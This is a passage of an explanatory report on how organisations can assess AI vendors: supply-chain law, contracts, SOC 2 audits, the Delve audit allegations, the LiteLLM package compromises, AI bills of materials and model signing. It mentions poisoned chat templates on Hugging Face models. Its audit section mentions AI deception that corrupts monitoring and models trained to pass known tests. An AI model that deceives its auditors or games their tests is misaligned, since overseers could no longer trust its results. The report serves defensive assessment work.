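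The documents most readily cite rapid change as the reason for the gaps. DeepSeek released its chatbot while the SANS draft was being edited, and Abugharbia and colleagues described their advice as a snapshot. The AI RMF predates the Model Context Protocol by almost two years. Malicious skills for agents and the new retention rules for Fable models both date from 2026, so no document from 2025 could have described them. Government policy also changed in 2025, when one executive order required software suppliers to provide machine-readable proof of how they had built their products and a second withdrew the requirement.

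Yet the attackers who reached LiteLLM, Drift's customers and Vercel used stolen credentials, which are an old weakness. Some of those credentials gave far more access than their task required. Guidance on credentials could have been as specific in 2020 as it is now. Rapid change is a good reason to keep lists of model names and attack types out of a standard, but it doesn't justify leaving out deletion dates or limits on access.

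These explanations don't account for organisations that ignore good advice. Participants at the summit blamed weak incentives for this. Some companies treat an SBOM as a formality and supply the minimum, and people often start to care about security only after an attack, because an unfixed flaw doesn't interrupt their daily work. Several participants thought that only regulation would change this, while others feared that making producers liable would discourage new products. The summit was small and its speakers were anonymous, so these are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they match the 37% figure and come from people who regularly deal with vendors.

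### Where security specialists rank supply chains

*AI Security Priorities* gives some indication of how much priority specialists give supply chain security. For the paper, the AI security company Irregular and the research institute RAND consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Fourteen attended a workshop to refine and score possible priorities, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. The results are two lists of ten priorities, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness.

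Neither list has an item on supply chains. They appear only in the description of incident response plans, which ranked third for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance.

This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the agenda concentrates on frontier AI (the most capable models and the companies that develop them), and several of its priorities concern the theft of model weights. A group of hospital or insurance security chiefs would probably have produced a different list. The ranking does show that a prominent effort to set priorities for "AI security" focused mainly on the developers' problems, as many of the guidance documents do.

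Its seventh-ranked priority, developing protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems, would nevertheless help buyers a good deal. An auditor could inspect a provider's logs, component lists and release process on behalf of thousands of customers who would never get to see them, and a common protocol would have to define what counts as a failure. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells auditing services and could profit from the recommendation, so RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper.

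## What evidence can a buyer get from an AI vendor, and how reliable is it?

A buyer who cannot inspect a vendor's systems has to rely on documents. The law requires some of them, and the buyer has to ask for the rest, mainly contract terms, auditors' reports and answers to questionnaires. The vendor usually writes these documents or pays someone else to, so their reliability depends a good deal on who checks them and on the consequences of a false statement.

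### What the law requires suppliers to disclose

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most chatbots, to prepare documentation for businesses that build on them. It covers the model's capabilities and limits, its licence, how to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. They have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before Article 53 took effect. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

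The vendor of the insurer's claims tool can get this documentation from the model provider because it builds the product, but the insurer only uses the tool and has no right to the documentation under Article 53. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to prepare the documentation unless the Act classes the model as a systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary. The exemption makes sense for facts that anyone can find in the published files, such as the model's size, but readers can't tell from them where the training data came from.

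Article 25(4) applies to products that the Act calls high-risk, such as AI for hiring or credit scoring. The company that sells such a product must have a written agreement with each supplier of its AI components on the information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the duties probably won't help the insurer, because the high-risk list includes AI that sets prices for life and health insurance but not a tool that summarises motor claims.

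The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or that a severe security incident has affected it. They must also tell the affected users. An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into the product, which seems to describe the October attack on LiteLLM. The Act may cover a free package from a company that also sells a paid edition, depending on how the company makes money from the package. Volunteers who publish code without any commercial purpose are exempt, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. The Act does not cover most purely hosted services, so it helps a vendor that installs a gateway more than it helps an insurer that uses a website.

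An insurer in the EU would get more help from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. DORA requires these firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to sign contracts that state, among other things, where the supplier processes data and how the firm gets its data back. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs the right to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving. These duties fall on the financial firm, but a vendor that wants financial customers has to accept the terms. European supervisors directly oversee only the suppliers they have designated as critical. The 19 companies on their first list, from November 2025, include the big American cloud providers but no company that mainly develops AI models.

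The United States has no comparable federal law for private buyers, but the government sets terms for its own purchases. A memo from the White House budget office, M-25-22 (April 2025), tells agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It exempts common commercial products with AI built in, presumably including a word processor with an added summary feature. A second memo, M-26-04 (December 2025), is mainly about political bias, but it also tells agencies that buy language models to obtain an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, and a way to report bad answers. In January 2026 the same office dropped the standard form on which software suppliers had vouched for their security practices, and let each agency decide what to ask for. Private buyers benefit only if vendors publish the documents they write for the government.

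### What a contract can add

For most private buyers, a contract is the only way to get an enforceable promise about AI. The insurer's contract could forbid the vendor and its suppliers to train on claims, and require all of them to delete the text after a fixed number of days. A clause that binds only the vendor would not cover the copy in the model provider's logs. The contract could also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model or adding a subcontractor, and allow the insurer to cancel without penalty.

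How soon a vendor must tell a buyer about an incident depends on which event starts the notice period. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected records 16 days after discovering its breach. Under a clause requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, Mixpanel would have had to warn OpenAI almost two weeks sooner. If the notice period began only once Mixpanel had confirmed which customers were affected, the contract might have allowed the whole delay.

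An audit clause lets the buyer or its auditor inspect the vendor. An exit clause should cover the return of data in a usable format, proof of deletion, and continued service for long enough that the buyer can move elsewhere. Standard terms often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees, so the buyer may recover little of its losses even after a clear breach of contract.

A vendor also cannot give a buyer rights that it does not have itself. If the claims tool's vendor had promised sixty days' notice of every model change, it would have broken that promise when the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within hours. A vendor that readily agrees to sixty days' notice may not have read its own provider's terms. A promise to tell the insurer within one working day of learning about a change is weaker, but the vendor can keep it.

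Small buyers rarely get these terms because the vendor has little reason to negotiate. A hosted service with thousands of customers runs one system for all of them, so giving one customer a special retention period takes extra engineering. Negotiating is also expensive for the buyer, since twenty hours of legal work at $400 an hour comes to $8,000, which may be more than a small company pays for the tool in a year. A small buyer might do better to ask for the terms the vendor already gives banks, since a vendor that sells to EU financial firms should have a DORA addendum ready.

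Small buyers in Europe have some rights without negotiating. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a vendor that processes personal data for a customer to sign a contract that commits it to report breaches without undue delay, announce new subcontractors, delete or return the data when the service ends, and permit audits. In practice, many vendors publish a list of subcontractors, let customers cancel if they object to a new one, and offer an auditor's report instead of an inspection.

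### What SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates examine

The auditor's report is usually a SOC 2, which follows rules set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The auditor examines the vendor's controls, meaning safeguards such as closing an employee's accounts on the day they leave. To test that control, an auditor might pick twenty-five former employees and compare their leaving dates with the dates their accounts were closed.

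| Document | What the auditor examines | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the controls are suitably designed | A single date |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls also worked in practice | A past period, often 3 to 12 months |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the company's system for managing information security meets the standard | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
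| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether its system for managing AI meets the standard | Usually three years, with yearly checks |

According to TechInformed, a SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the vendor chooses which of the others to include. The vendor also describes the system that the auditor will examine, and can leave its own suppliers' controls out of the examination, which accountants call the carve-out method. The claims tool's vendor could have a flawless report that lists the model provider as a supplier but contains no tests of that provider's controls. Buyers who read only the auditor's opinion on the first pages will miss this.

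None of these documents certifies how a model behaves. An auditor can confirm that the vendor tests each new model and that a manager approves the result, but the vendor would still pass if its test were too weak to catch a model that leaves out policy exclusions. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limit, although it sounds closest to a certificate for AI. A Type II report for 2025 may also cover a period when the vendor used a model it has since replaced.

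SOC 2 reports are still useful for ordinary security. A careful auditor who finds that five of twenty-five former employees still have open accounts will list them as exceptions, and a buyer would have trouble learning this any other way. The AICPA has proposed updates to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

### Questionnaires written for AI

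Many buyers also send the vendor a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a free one called the AI-CAIQ, based on its catalogue of 243 AI controls. Vendors can post their completed answers in the group's public registry. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, sells the SIG, a general questionnaire with a section on AI. In the 2025 edition, the short version had roughly 130 questions and the main version more than 600.

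A standard form saves vendors from answering differently worded versions of the same questions. But many of its questions ask whether a control exists, and a vendor can truthfully say yes to almost any such question. Before the March attack, LiteLLM could have said that it scanned its software for known flaws, and the attackers got in through that scanner. The questions on the right below are harder to answer with a reassuring sentence.

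| Weak question | Stronger question |
|---|---|
| Do you protect customer data? | After how many days do you, and each company you send it to, delete a claim? |
| Do you assess your AI suppliers? | Which companies received our text last month, and which of them may train on it? |
| Do you test your models? | What result would have stopped you from releasing the current version? |
| Do you follow least privilege? | What can your access token do in our systems, and which of those permissions could you give up? |
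| Do you have an incident response plan? | How many days passed between discovering your last incident and telling customers? |

There is little evidence on whether vendors' questionnaire answers predict breaches, and there seems to be none for questionnaires about AI. The closest evidence comes from *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), in which the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that reported hardening their systems, for example by switching off features they did not need, were less than a fifth as likely to have had an incident. These companies are probably careful in other ways too, which may explain their better record more than the hardening itself. Questionnaire answers can therefore be informative, but those given to customers may be less reliable than those given to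 insurers. A company that misleads its insurer may lose its cover, whereas a vendor that exaggerates to a customer often risks nothing unless the contract makes the answers binding.

Asking for proof of a few answers makes all of them more reliable. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, suggests that companies pick five to ten of their own controls at random and check that current evidence exists for each. A buyer can check a vendor's answers the same way. If a fifth of the answers are false and the evidence would expose them, checking eight at random has an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of finding at least one. If only one answer in fifty is false, the chance falls to 15%.

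### The Delve allegations

In 2026, a dispute about a company called Delve raised doubts about whether the evidence buyers check is real. Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023 to speed up SOC 2 and ISO certification with AI. Its software helped customers gather evidence and passed it to audit firms. By March 2026 Delve counted more than 1,700 customers.

The previous December, somebody emailed a few hundred of Delve's customers to say that it had left a spreadsheet of confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. An employee of one customer investigated with people from others and published the results in March in *Delve*, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). The report mainly alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and that compliant audit firms signed them. DeepDelver estimates that two firms handled more than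 99% of Delve's customers over six months. Delve's software also allegedly supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened. It let new customers publish a web page listing security measures before doing any work.

The low price should perhaps have been a warning. Delve first asked DeepDelver's employer for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then came down to $6,000 and offered to include ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver writes that the employer received only an automated scan.

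An analysis of the leaked reports, summarised by IANS, found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports gave the auditor's conclusion in the same words, with the same word missing from one sentence.

Delve denied the allegations on 20 March. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that its minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit. It also argues that reports based on the same standard will naturally resemble each other.

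That argument explains part of the evidence, since auditors' opinions use a lot of standard wording and one faulty template could put the same mistake into 259 honest reports. It does not explain another allegation, that auditors' conclusions were written before the observation period had ended, because an auditor cannot know in advance whether a control will work. Delve also says that customers receive a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This may be harmless if the draft contains only the description of the company's systems, which the customer is responsible for writing, but it would be a serious problem if the draft already contained test results.

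Delve's position softened over the next two weeks. On 24 March, it offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. Its chief executive, Kaushik, then admitted in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short" of its own standards as it grew. Delve had removed some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that touched the audits. Kaushik still rejected the fraud allegation and blamed an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen its data. His account also confirms that the leaked spreadsheet came from Delve, although he said the articles took the data out of context and mixed it with fabrications.

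The accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). No court or regulator is known to have decided whether Delve committed fraud. The admitted failings and the removal of audit firms make it reasonable to distrust an older report prepared through Delve until another auditor has repeated the work, but they don't show that any particular customer's report was false.

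By then, at least one listed company had relied on a Delve report to call itself "SOC 2 Type II audited" in filings with the US financial regulator, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

### LiteLLM's two certifications

LiteLLM, a Delve customer, advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report of 26 March that Delve had handled the work. The attackers had published the malicious LiteLLM packages on 24 March, the day Delve offered its free audits. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would renew both certifications with Vanta, a Delve competitor. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia did not mention Delve but added that the company was looking for independent auditors to check its compliance.

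The bad paperwork may have had nothing to do with the attack. A good auditor might have noticed that the scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials. But SOC 2 auditors work from samples and from the controls a company describes, and few would have checked which version of a scanner the build pipeline fetched. LiteLLM already had a new SOC 2 Type II report when the October attack came. Its announcement, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, mentioned ISO 27001 only as something the company was working on with Vanta.

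One of the lawsuits over the Mercor breach also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve as defendants, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, so a court may have to consider the connection anyway. If the plaintiffs won against Delve, companies that help produce compliance reports could become liable to people who had never read those reports.

### Who checks the auditors

Other accountants check the work of SOC 2 auditors, though not often. Firms in the AICPA's peer review programme are reviewed once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who reads a single SOC 2 file may find it complete and sensible, and would have to compare several to see that they are all the same.

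The AICPA tightened these reviews in May 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). The article doesn't mention Delve, but it addresses much the same problem. An audit firm breaches professional standards if it fails to respond to each client's own risks and so produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonably short, or there are other warning signs, reviewers may now compare about five of its SOC 2 audits. The guidance weakens Delve's argument about standardisation, because companies as different as a hospital supplier and a video start-up should not have the same risks, even if they can reasonably have the same list of controls.

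A buyer can use some of the checks IANS recommends, such as asking whether the auditor designed its own tests, whether it has a business relationship with the company that supplied the compliance software, and how many clients it audits a year. If a firm has ten auditors and signs 1,000 reports a year, each report gets about two working days of one person's time, which is not enough to test a company's controls properly.

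### A proposal to audit AI developers

Even a properly conducted SOC 2 audit would not cover a model's behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of audit for companies whose models are at most about a year behind the best. Outside experts would get access to confidential information, check what the company says about safety and security, and publish their conclusions. They would examine the whole company, because a result for one model can mislead. The company may run riskier versions for particular customers, or change a filter soon after the audit.

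The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are the researchers' own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, and some internal documents | Anything the company deliberately hides |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
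| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tests of the hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year and considered AAL-4 infeasible then. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-2 would be much more useful to buyers because auditors would verify that the model they examined is the one customers are using, which customers generally can't check themselves.

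Cost is a weaker objection to auditing large developers than small ones. If a provider passed the cost of a $1 million audit on to its 10,000 business customers, they would pay an average of $100 each. Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost a vendor with $3 million in annual revenue a tenth of that revenue. The proposal doesn't cover such vendors, so the insurer might learn a lot about the model provider but nothing about the vendor it buys from.

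Developers also worry about confidentiality. An auditor with access to a model's weights could leak them or lose them to theft, and one that works for two rivals could carry secrets from one to the other. Privacy law and export controls may also restrict what some auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, such as having a small team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side hide its material from the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Auditors need secrecy too, since a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass.

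The Delve affair also raised the question of who pays the auditor, since a company that hires its own can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard contracts that make it harder to shop around, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. From AAL-3 upwards, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay. At the two lower levels, the only realistic ones for now, the company could still pay, and the auditors would be unlikely to detect fraud. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and might do these audits themselves, so they could benefit from the proposal, but they are also the people most likely to know what such an audit involves.

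Under the proposal, auditors should also draw an unfavourable conclusion if a developer denies access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. A buyer can apply the same rule at no cost when a vendor refuses to answer a questionnaire, provided there is another vendor to buy from.

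## What can bills of materials and digital signatures prove?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, and a vendor can send one to a buyer who has no way to inspect the program. The vendor usually writes the list itself, so it proves little on its own. Digital signatures are stronger evidence, but only of who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, and neither they nor SBOMs show that a product is safe.

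An SBOM is most useful on the day of an attack. In October, the attacker was testing cloud credentials stolen from LiteLLM users within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious version, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). A company with SBOMs for all its software can search them for that version in seconds. Without them, somebody has to ask every team and every vendor. (The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release, less than half of what the March pattern would have suggested.)

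### What goes into an SBOM

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* is the current official list of what an SBOM should contain. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in July 2026 with agencies from 13 other countries. The list has 17 fields, ten of them new since the 2021 version. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who wrote it, when and with what tool.

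An SBOM should include the libraries that other libraries need, and the vendor should issue a new one with every release. If a field is empty, its author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. Either answer is useful to a buyer, because not knowing who made a library is a different problem from refusing to disclose it.

The 17 fields apply to AI systems and hosted services too, but CISA added none specifically for them. CISA warns that some hosted services change so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the vendor and the customer.

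### What an AIBOM adds

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists models and data as well as software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its own list of 50 minimum elements. Thirteen describe each model, including its version, producer, licence, hash, training methods and the parent model it was fine-tuned from. Ten describe each dataset, including where it came from and whether it contains personal data. Others describe the whole system, including which outside services receive data. The insurer would learn about the model provider from this last element.

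The G7 list covers test results in less detail. It includes security benchmarks and operating figures such as uptime, but has no element for how accurately a system does its job. A vendor would have to put accuracy results in a linked document.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US think tank IST, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that the G7 elements are not really a minimum, because the G7 document calls them "not mandatory". They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too vague to fill in consistently. Their shorter list focuses on names, versions, hashes, licences and suppliers. Even some of these are hard to fill in. For example, a folder of documents that changes every day has no single hash.

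The origin of training data is even harder to establish. Many of the largest developers treat it as a trade secret, so it will often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want the AIBOM to record these gaps as unknowns.

### An AIBOM for the claims tool

Below is a short AIBOM that the vendor of the insurer's claims tool might supply. The entries are invented, apart from LiteLLM's version number.

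| Field | Entry | Can the insurer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | LiteLLM 1.106.2, with hash | Partly: PyPI's file should have this hash |
| Search model | policy-search-small, revision 8c1f, with hash | Partly: the file on the model hub should have this hash |
| Search model's parent | general-search-base | No, it rests on the word of whoever uploaded the model |
| Search model's licence | Apache 2.0 | Yes, on the hub |
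| Search model's training data | Public web pages and insurance questions | No, the uploader's word again |
| Main model | Dated name on a model API; hash unknown | No, only that the provider offers a model with this name |
| Main model's training data | Unknown | No, though the provider may publish a summary |
| Companies that receive claims | Model provider, cloud host | No, the vendor's word |
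| Tests | 384 of 400 summaries listed every relevant exclusion | Yes, by repeating the test on its own claims |

"Partly" means that the insurer can confirm that the component exists and look up its known flaws, but can't confirm that the vendor's computers run it. A buyer that installs software on its own machines can also scan the program for components missing from the list. For a hosted service, the most useful row is probably the last one, which isn't about components.

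The unverifiable rows still have some value. If the contract makes the AIBOM binding, a vendor that secretly sends claims to a third company has breached that contract.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

Programs can only search bills of materials if vendors write them in a standard format. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and both now have fields for AI.

| | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
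| Maintained by | Linux Foundation | OWASP and the standards body Ecma |
| A model appears as | A package with extra fields, such as energy use and degree of autonomy | A component with a model card (a structured description) attached |
| Parent model | A link between two entries | A "pedigree" under the model's entry |
| Datasets | Separate entries, linked to the model as training or test data | Separate entries, or part of the model card |
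| Test results | Names of measures and their values | The same, with optional margins of error and results for subgroups |

CycloneDX would suit the insurer slightly better, because the vendor could report results for injury claims separately. SPDX makes it easier to follow one dataset through several models. CISA advises organisations to accept either. The AI fields are optional in both formats, so a valid file can contain almost nothing about the model.

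### How complete are AIBOMs for public models?

AI bills of materials are not very complete, according to Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They ran OWASP's free AIBOM generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator reads a model's page and files, writes a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

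Even 54 is flattering, because every file got 20 points for four fields that describe the AIBOM itself, such as its format and serial number. The fields about the model were much emptier:

| Information | Share of AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |

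Almost every file also had a description of the model, but only 211 of them contained more than placeholder text.

Some of these gaps must come from the generator. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models, yet Google's page for its Gemma models, which are in the sample, has a section on intended use. Several other fields that came out at 0% have SPDX names, although the generator writes CycloneDX. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. The percentages therefore measure what one tool could find, and developers have probably documented more. But the differences between models are informative. Among models that listed both a dataset and a paper, 49% also described their limitations, compared with 7% of models that listed neither.

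A generator can also fill in fields incorrectly. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that collects records while a model trains and uses a small language model to turn them into SPDX descriptions. In a trial on eight open-source projects, it filled in 124 fields. The researchers rated 59% of them perfect and 32% good, which leaves about 11 with large omissions or factual errors, an average of more than one per project. Somebody who knows the project could correct those in a few minutes, but a buyer who receives the finished file can't tell which fields are wrong. The tool also has to run during training, so only the developer can use it.

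### How hashes and signatures work

SHA-256, the usual way to calculate a hash, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A user who has the correct hash can therefore detect any change. But if the hash is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

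A digital signature solves this problem. The maker of the file creates two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives to everyone. It calculates the file's hash *h* and combines it with the private key to produce a signature *s*. In RSA, one of the older methods, the calculation is

*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*,

where *d* is the private key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The user calculates the hash of the downloaded file and checks that it equals *s*^*e* mod *n*, where *e* and *n* form the public key.

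Suppose that *n* is 33, *e* is 3, *d* is 7 and the file's hash is 5. The signature is 5⁷ mod 33, which is 14. A user who knows only the 33 and the 3 calculates 14³ mod 33 and gets 5, so the signature fits. If an attacker changes the file and its hash becomes 6, the signature no longer fits, and the attacker needs the private key to make a new one. (With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 7 from the factors of 33. Real keys use an *n* of more than 600 digits.)

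The user also has to know that the public key belongs to the maker. After the October attack, LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its Docker images on the 23rd, but it didn't add the new key's fingerprint to its incident post until a week later. During that week, a careful user had less evidence for judging whether the new key was LiteLLM's or the attacker's.

### Signed build records and SLSA

A build system can document how it made a file, which a signature on the file alone doesn't reveal. It writes and signs a record of the source code it used, the instructions it followed and the hash of the finished file. The user checks the record's signature, compares the recorded hash with the downloaded file's hash, and confirms that the source code came from the expected place.

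Google's security staff recommended signed build records for AI in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists what is in a product, while a signed build record also covers how it was made. For a model, the record should include the training data and any changes made to that data before training.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard that grades these records. At Build Level 1, a record exists, but anyone could have forged it. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At Level 3, the service also keeps builds separate from one another and keeps the signing key away from the programs that run during the build. In March, Level 3 would have protected such a key from the compromised Trivy scanner, but not the PyPI password, which LiteLLM had put in the shared environment.

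Build records are harder to verify for models than for ordinary software because nobody can reproduce a model's weights by retraining it. Users therefore have to trust the system that signed the record.

### Do developers sign their models?

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models. A large model is usually a folder of many files, so the signing tool hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. Verifying the signature then fails if somebody changes, removes or adds a file.

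Hugging Face has let developers sign their uploads for years using GPG, an older system. Few did by 2024, and Chaudhuri and colleagues thought this was probably because developers had to manage keys and signing slowed uploads. The OpenSSF method can work without long-term keys, which removes the first problem. Nvidia now signs the models in its own catalogue, but Hugging Face doesn't require signatures, and there are few recent figures on how many of its models are signed. The G7 list won't help much either, because it includes a model's hash but has no element for a signature on the model.

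Wider signing would also leave many gaps. The original developer's signature isn't valid for the compressed copies that volunteers make, because compression changes the file. The volunteer can sign the copy, but then the user has to decide whether to trust the volunteer. Mir2k, the account that made two models on Hugging Face malicious by changing their chat templates, could have signed every version, including the malicious ones.

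### What would have exposed the LiteLLM releases?

Mozilla.ai's guide *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that in March the LiteLLM package on PyPI was compromised even though the source code on GitHub was clean. The attacker had uploaded the package directly, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline, and so could not have produced a genuine build record for it. If LiteLLM normally supplied such records, users whose installers required one would have been safe.

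In October, a signature check would have passed because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the malicious version. Comparing the source repository listed in the build record with the project's real repository could have revealed that the code came from a lookalike repository.

This works only if the record covers the right repository. LiteLLM publishes from a separate release repository, and build records made on GitHub often list only the repository that contains the pipeline's instructions. In October that repository was the genuine one, so the record would also have needed the address of the code that the pipeline fetched.

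A program could instead compare the finished package with the project's public source code. Singh found two startup files in the malicious version, a .pth file and sitecustomize.py. If the real repository had neither, comparing file names would have been enough to flag them. The attacker could have defeated both checks by putting the malware in the real repository, which the owner's stolen token allowed. But anyone following the project could then have seen the change, which is presumably why the attacker used a copy.

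### What keyless signing changes

In mid-November LiteLLM moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. This method still uses a key, but the key exists only for a few minutes. LiteLLM's pipeline proves its identity to a certificate service, which issues a short-lived certificate for a new key. The pipeline signs the release, a public log records the signature, and the pipeline discards the key. Users check that the certificate belongs to LiteLLM's pipeline instead of having to find the right public key.

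This prevents attackers from stealing a stored key and using it to sign malware on another computer. It would not have stopped the October attack, because the genuine pipeline would have received a valid certificate.

The public log offers a new way to notice such an attack. LiteLLM's maintainers could set an alert for every signature that doesn't match a planned release, but someone would have to be available to respond at any hour.

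### Does an AIBOM help attackers?

Some vendors refuse to share component lists because an attacker could use them, which is a reasonable worry. If the claims tool's AIBOM had listed LiteLLM 1.82.6 last May, any reader would have known that the gateway might have the database flaw announced in April.

However, a vendor can give the list to its customers without publishing it. CISA allows vendors to restrict access, as long as the restrictions don't stop authorised customers from using the list in their security tools. Attackers can also find victims without one. The people behind both LiteLLM attacks put malware in a popular package and waited to see who installed it.

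A vendor with 5,000 customers would find it harder to keep the list secret, since a thief needs to break into only one of them to get it. Such a vendor could keep the list to itself and promise to answer questions about it. Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with a requirement like this, under which vendors must know what is in their products and respond when a customer asks about a particular component. They concede that this relies on the vendor's word. It is also slower, because on the day of an attack all 5,000 customers will ask the same question at once. A contract could require the vendor to answer within, say, two hours, but even that might have been too slow in October. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared about two hours after the upload, so a customer who asked immediately could have waited until about four hours after the upload for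 an answer. By then the attacker was about to test the stolen credentials, or had already started.

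## How should an organisation assess an AI product before and after buying it?

An organisation that buys an AI product has to decide with incomplete evidence, because auditors' reports, AIBOMs and tests all leave gaps. The sensible approach is to find out what it can without much effort or expense, and to limit the harm the product could do if it has problems the organisation didn't find.

RockCyber, a consultancy that sells such assessments, describes six steps for a security team with about two weeks and no data scientist. The team sets a risk level for the product, sends the vendor a questionnaire, weighs the answers, agrees with the vendor who is responsible for which risk, decides, and sets a date for the next review. The insurer's claims tool would get the highest risk level because it handles doctors' letters, even though a claims handler reads every summary. A single level for the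 whole product doesn't show which parts are risky. The procedure in the table keeps most of RockCyber's steps, but it ranks each part separately and adds limits on access.

| Step | Question | Acceptable answer | Poor answer | What the insurer does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts | Which companies and components handle a claim? | Names and versions, including the provider used in an outage | "Leading AI providers" | Ranks every unnamed part as high |
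| Rank them | What could this part read, change or interrupt? | "The gateway sees every claim and holds the model keys" | "It's only middleware" | Sets the rank by access, whatever the supplier's size |
| Get evidence | Who checked this, and did they check this product? | A report whose scope includes the claims tool | A logo on a web page | Asks once more, then limits access |
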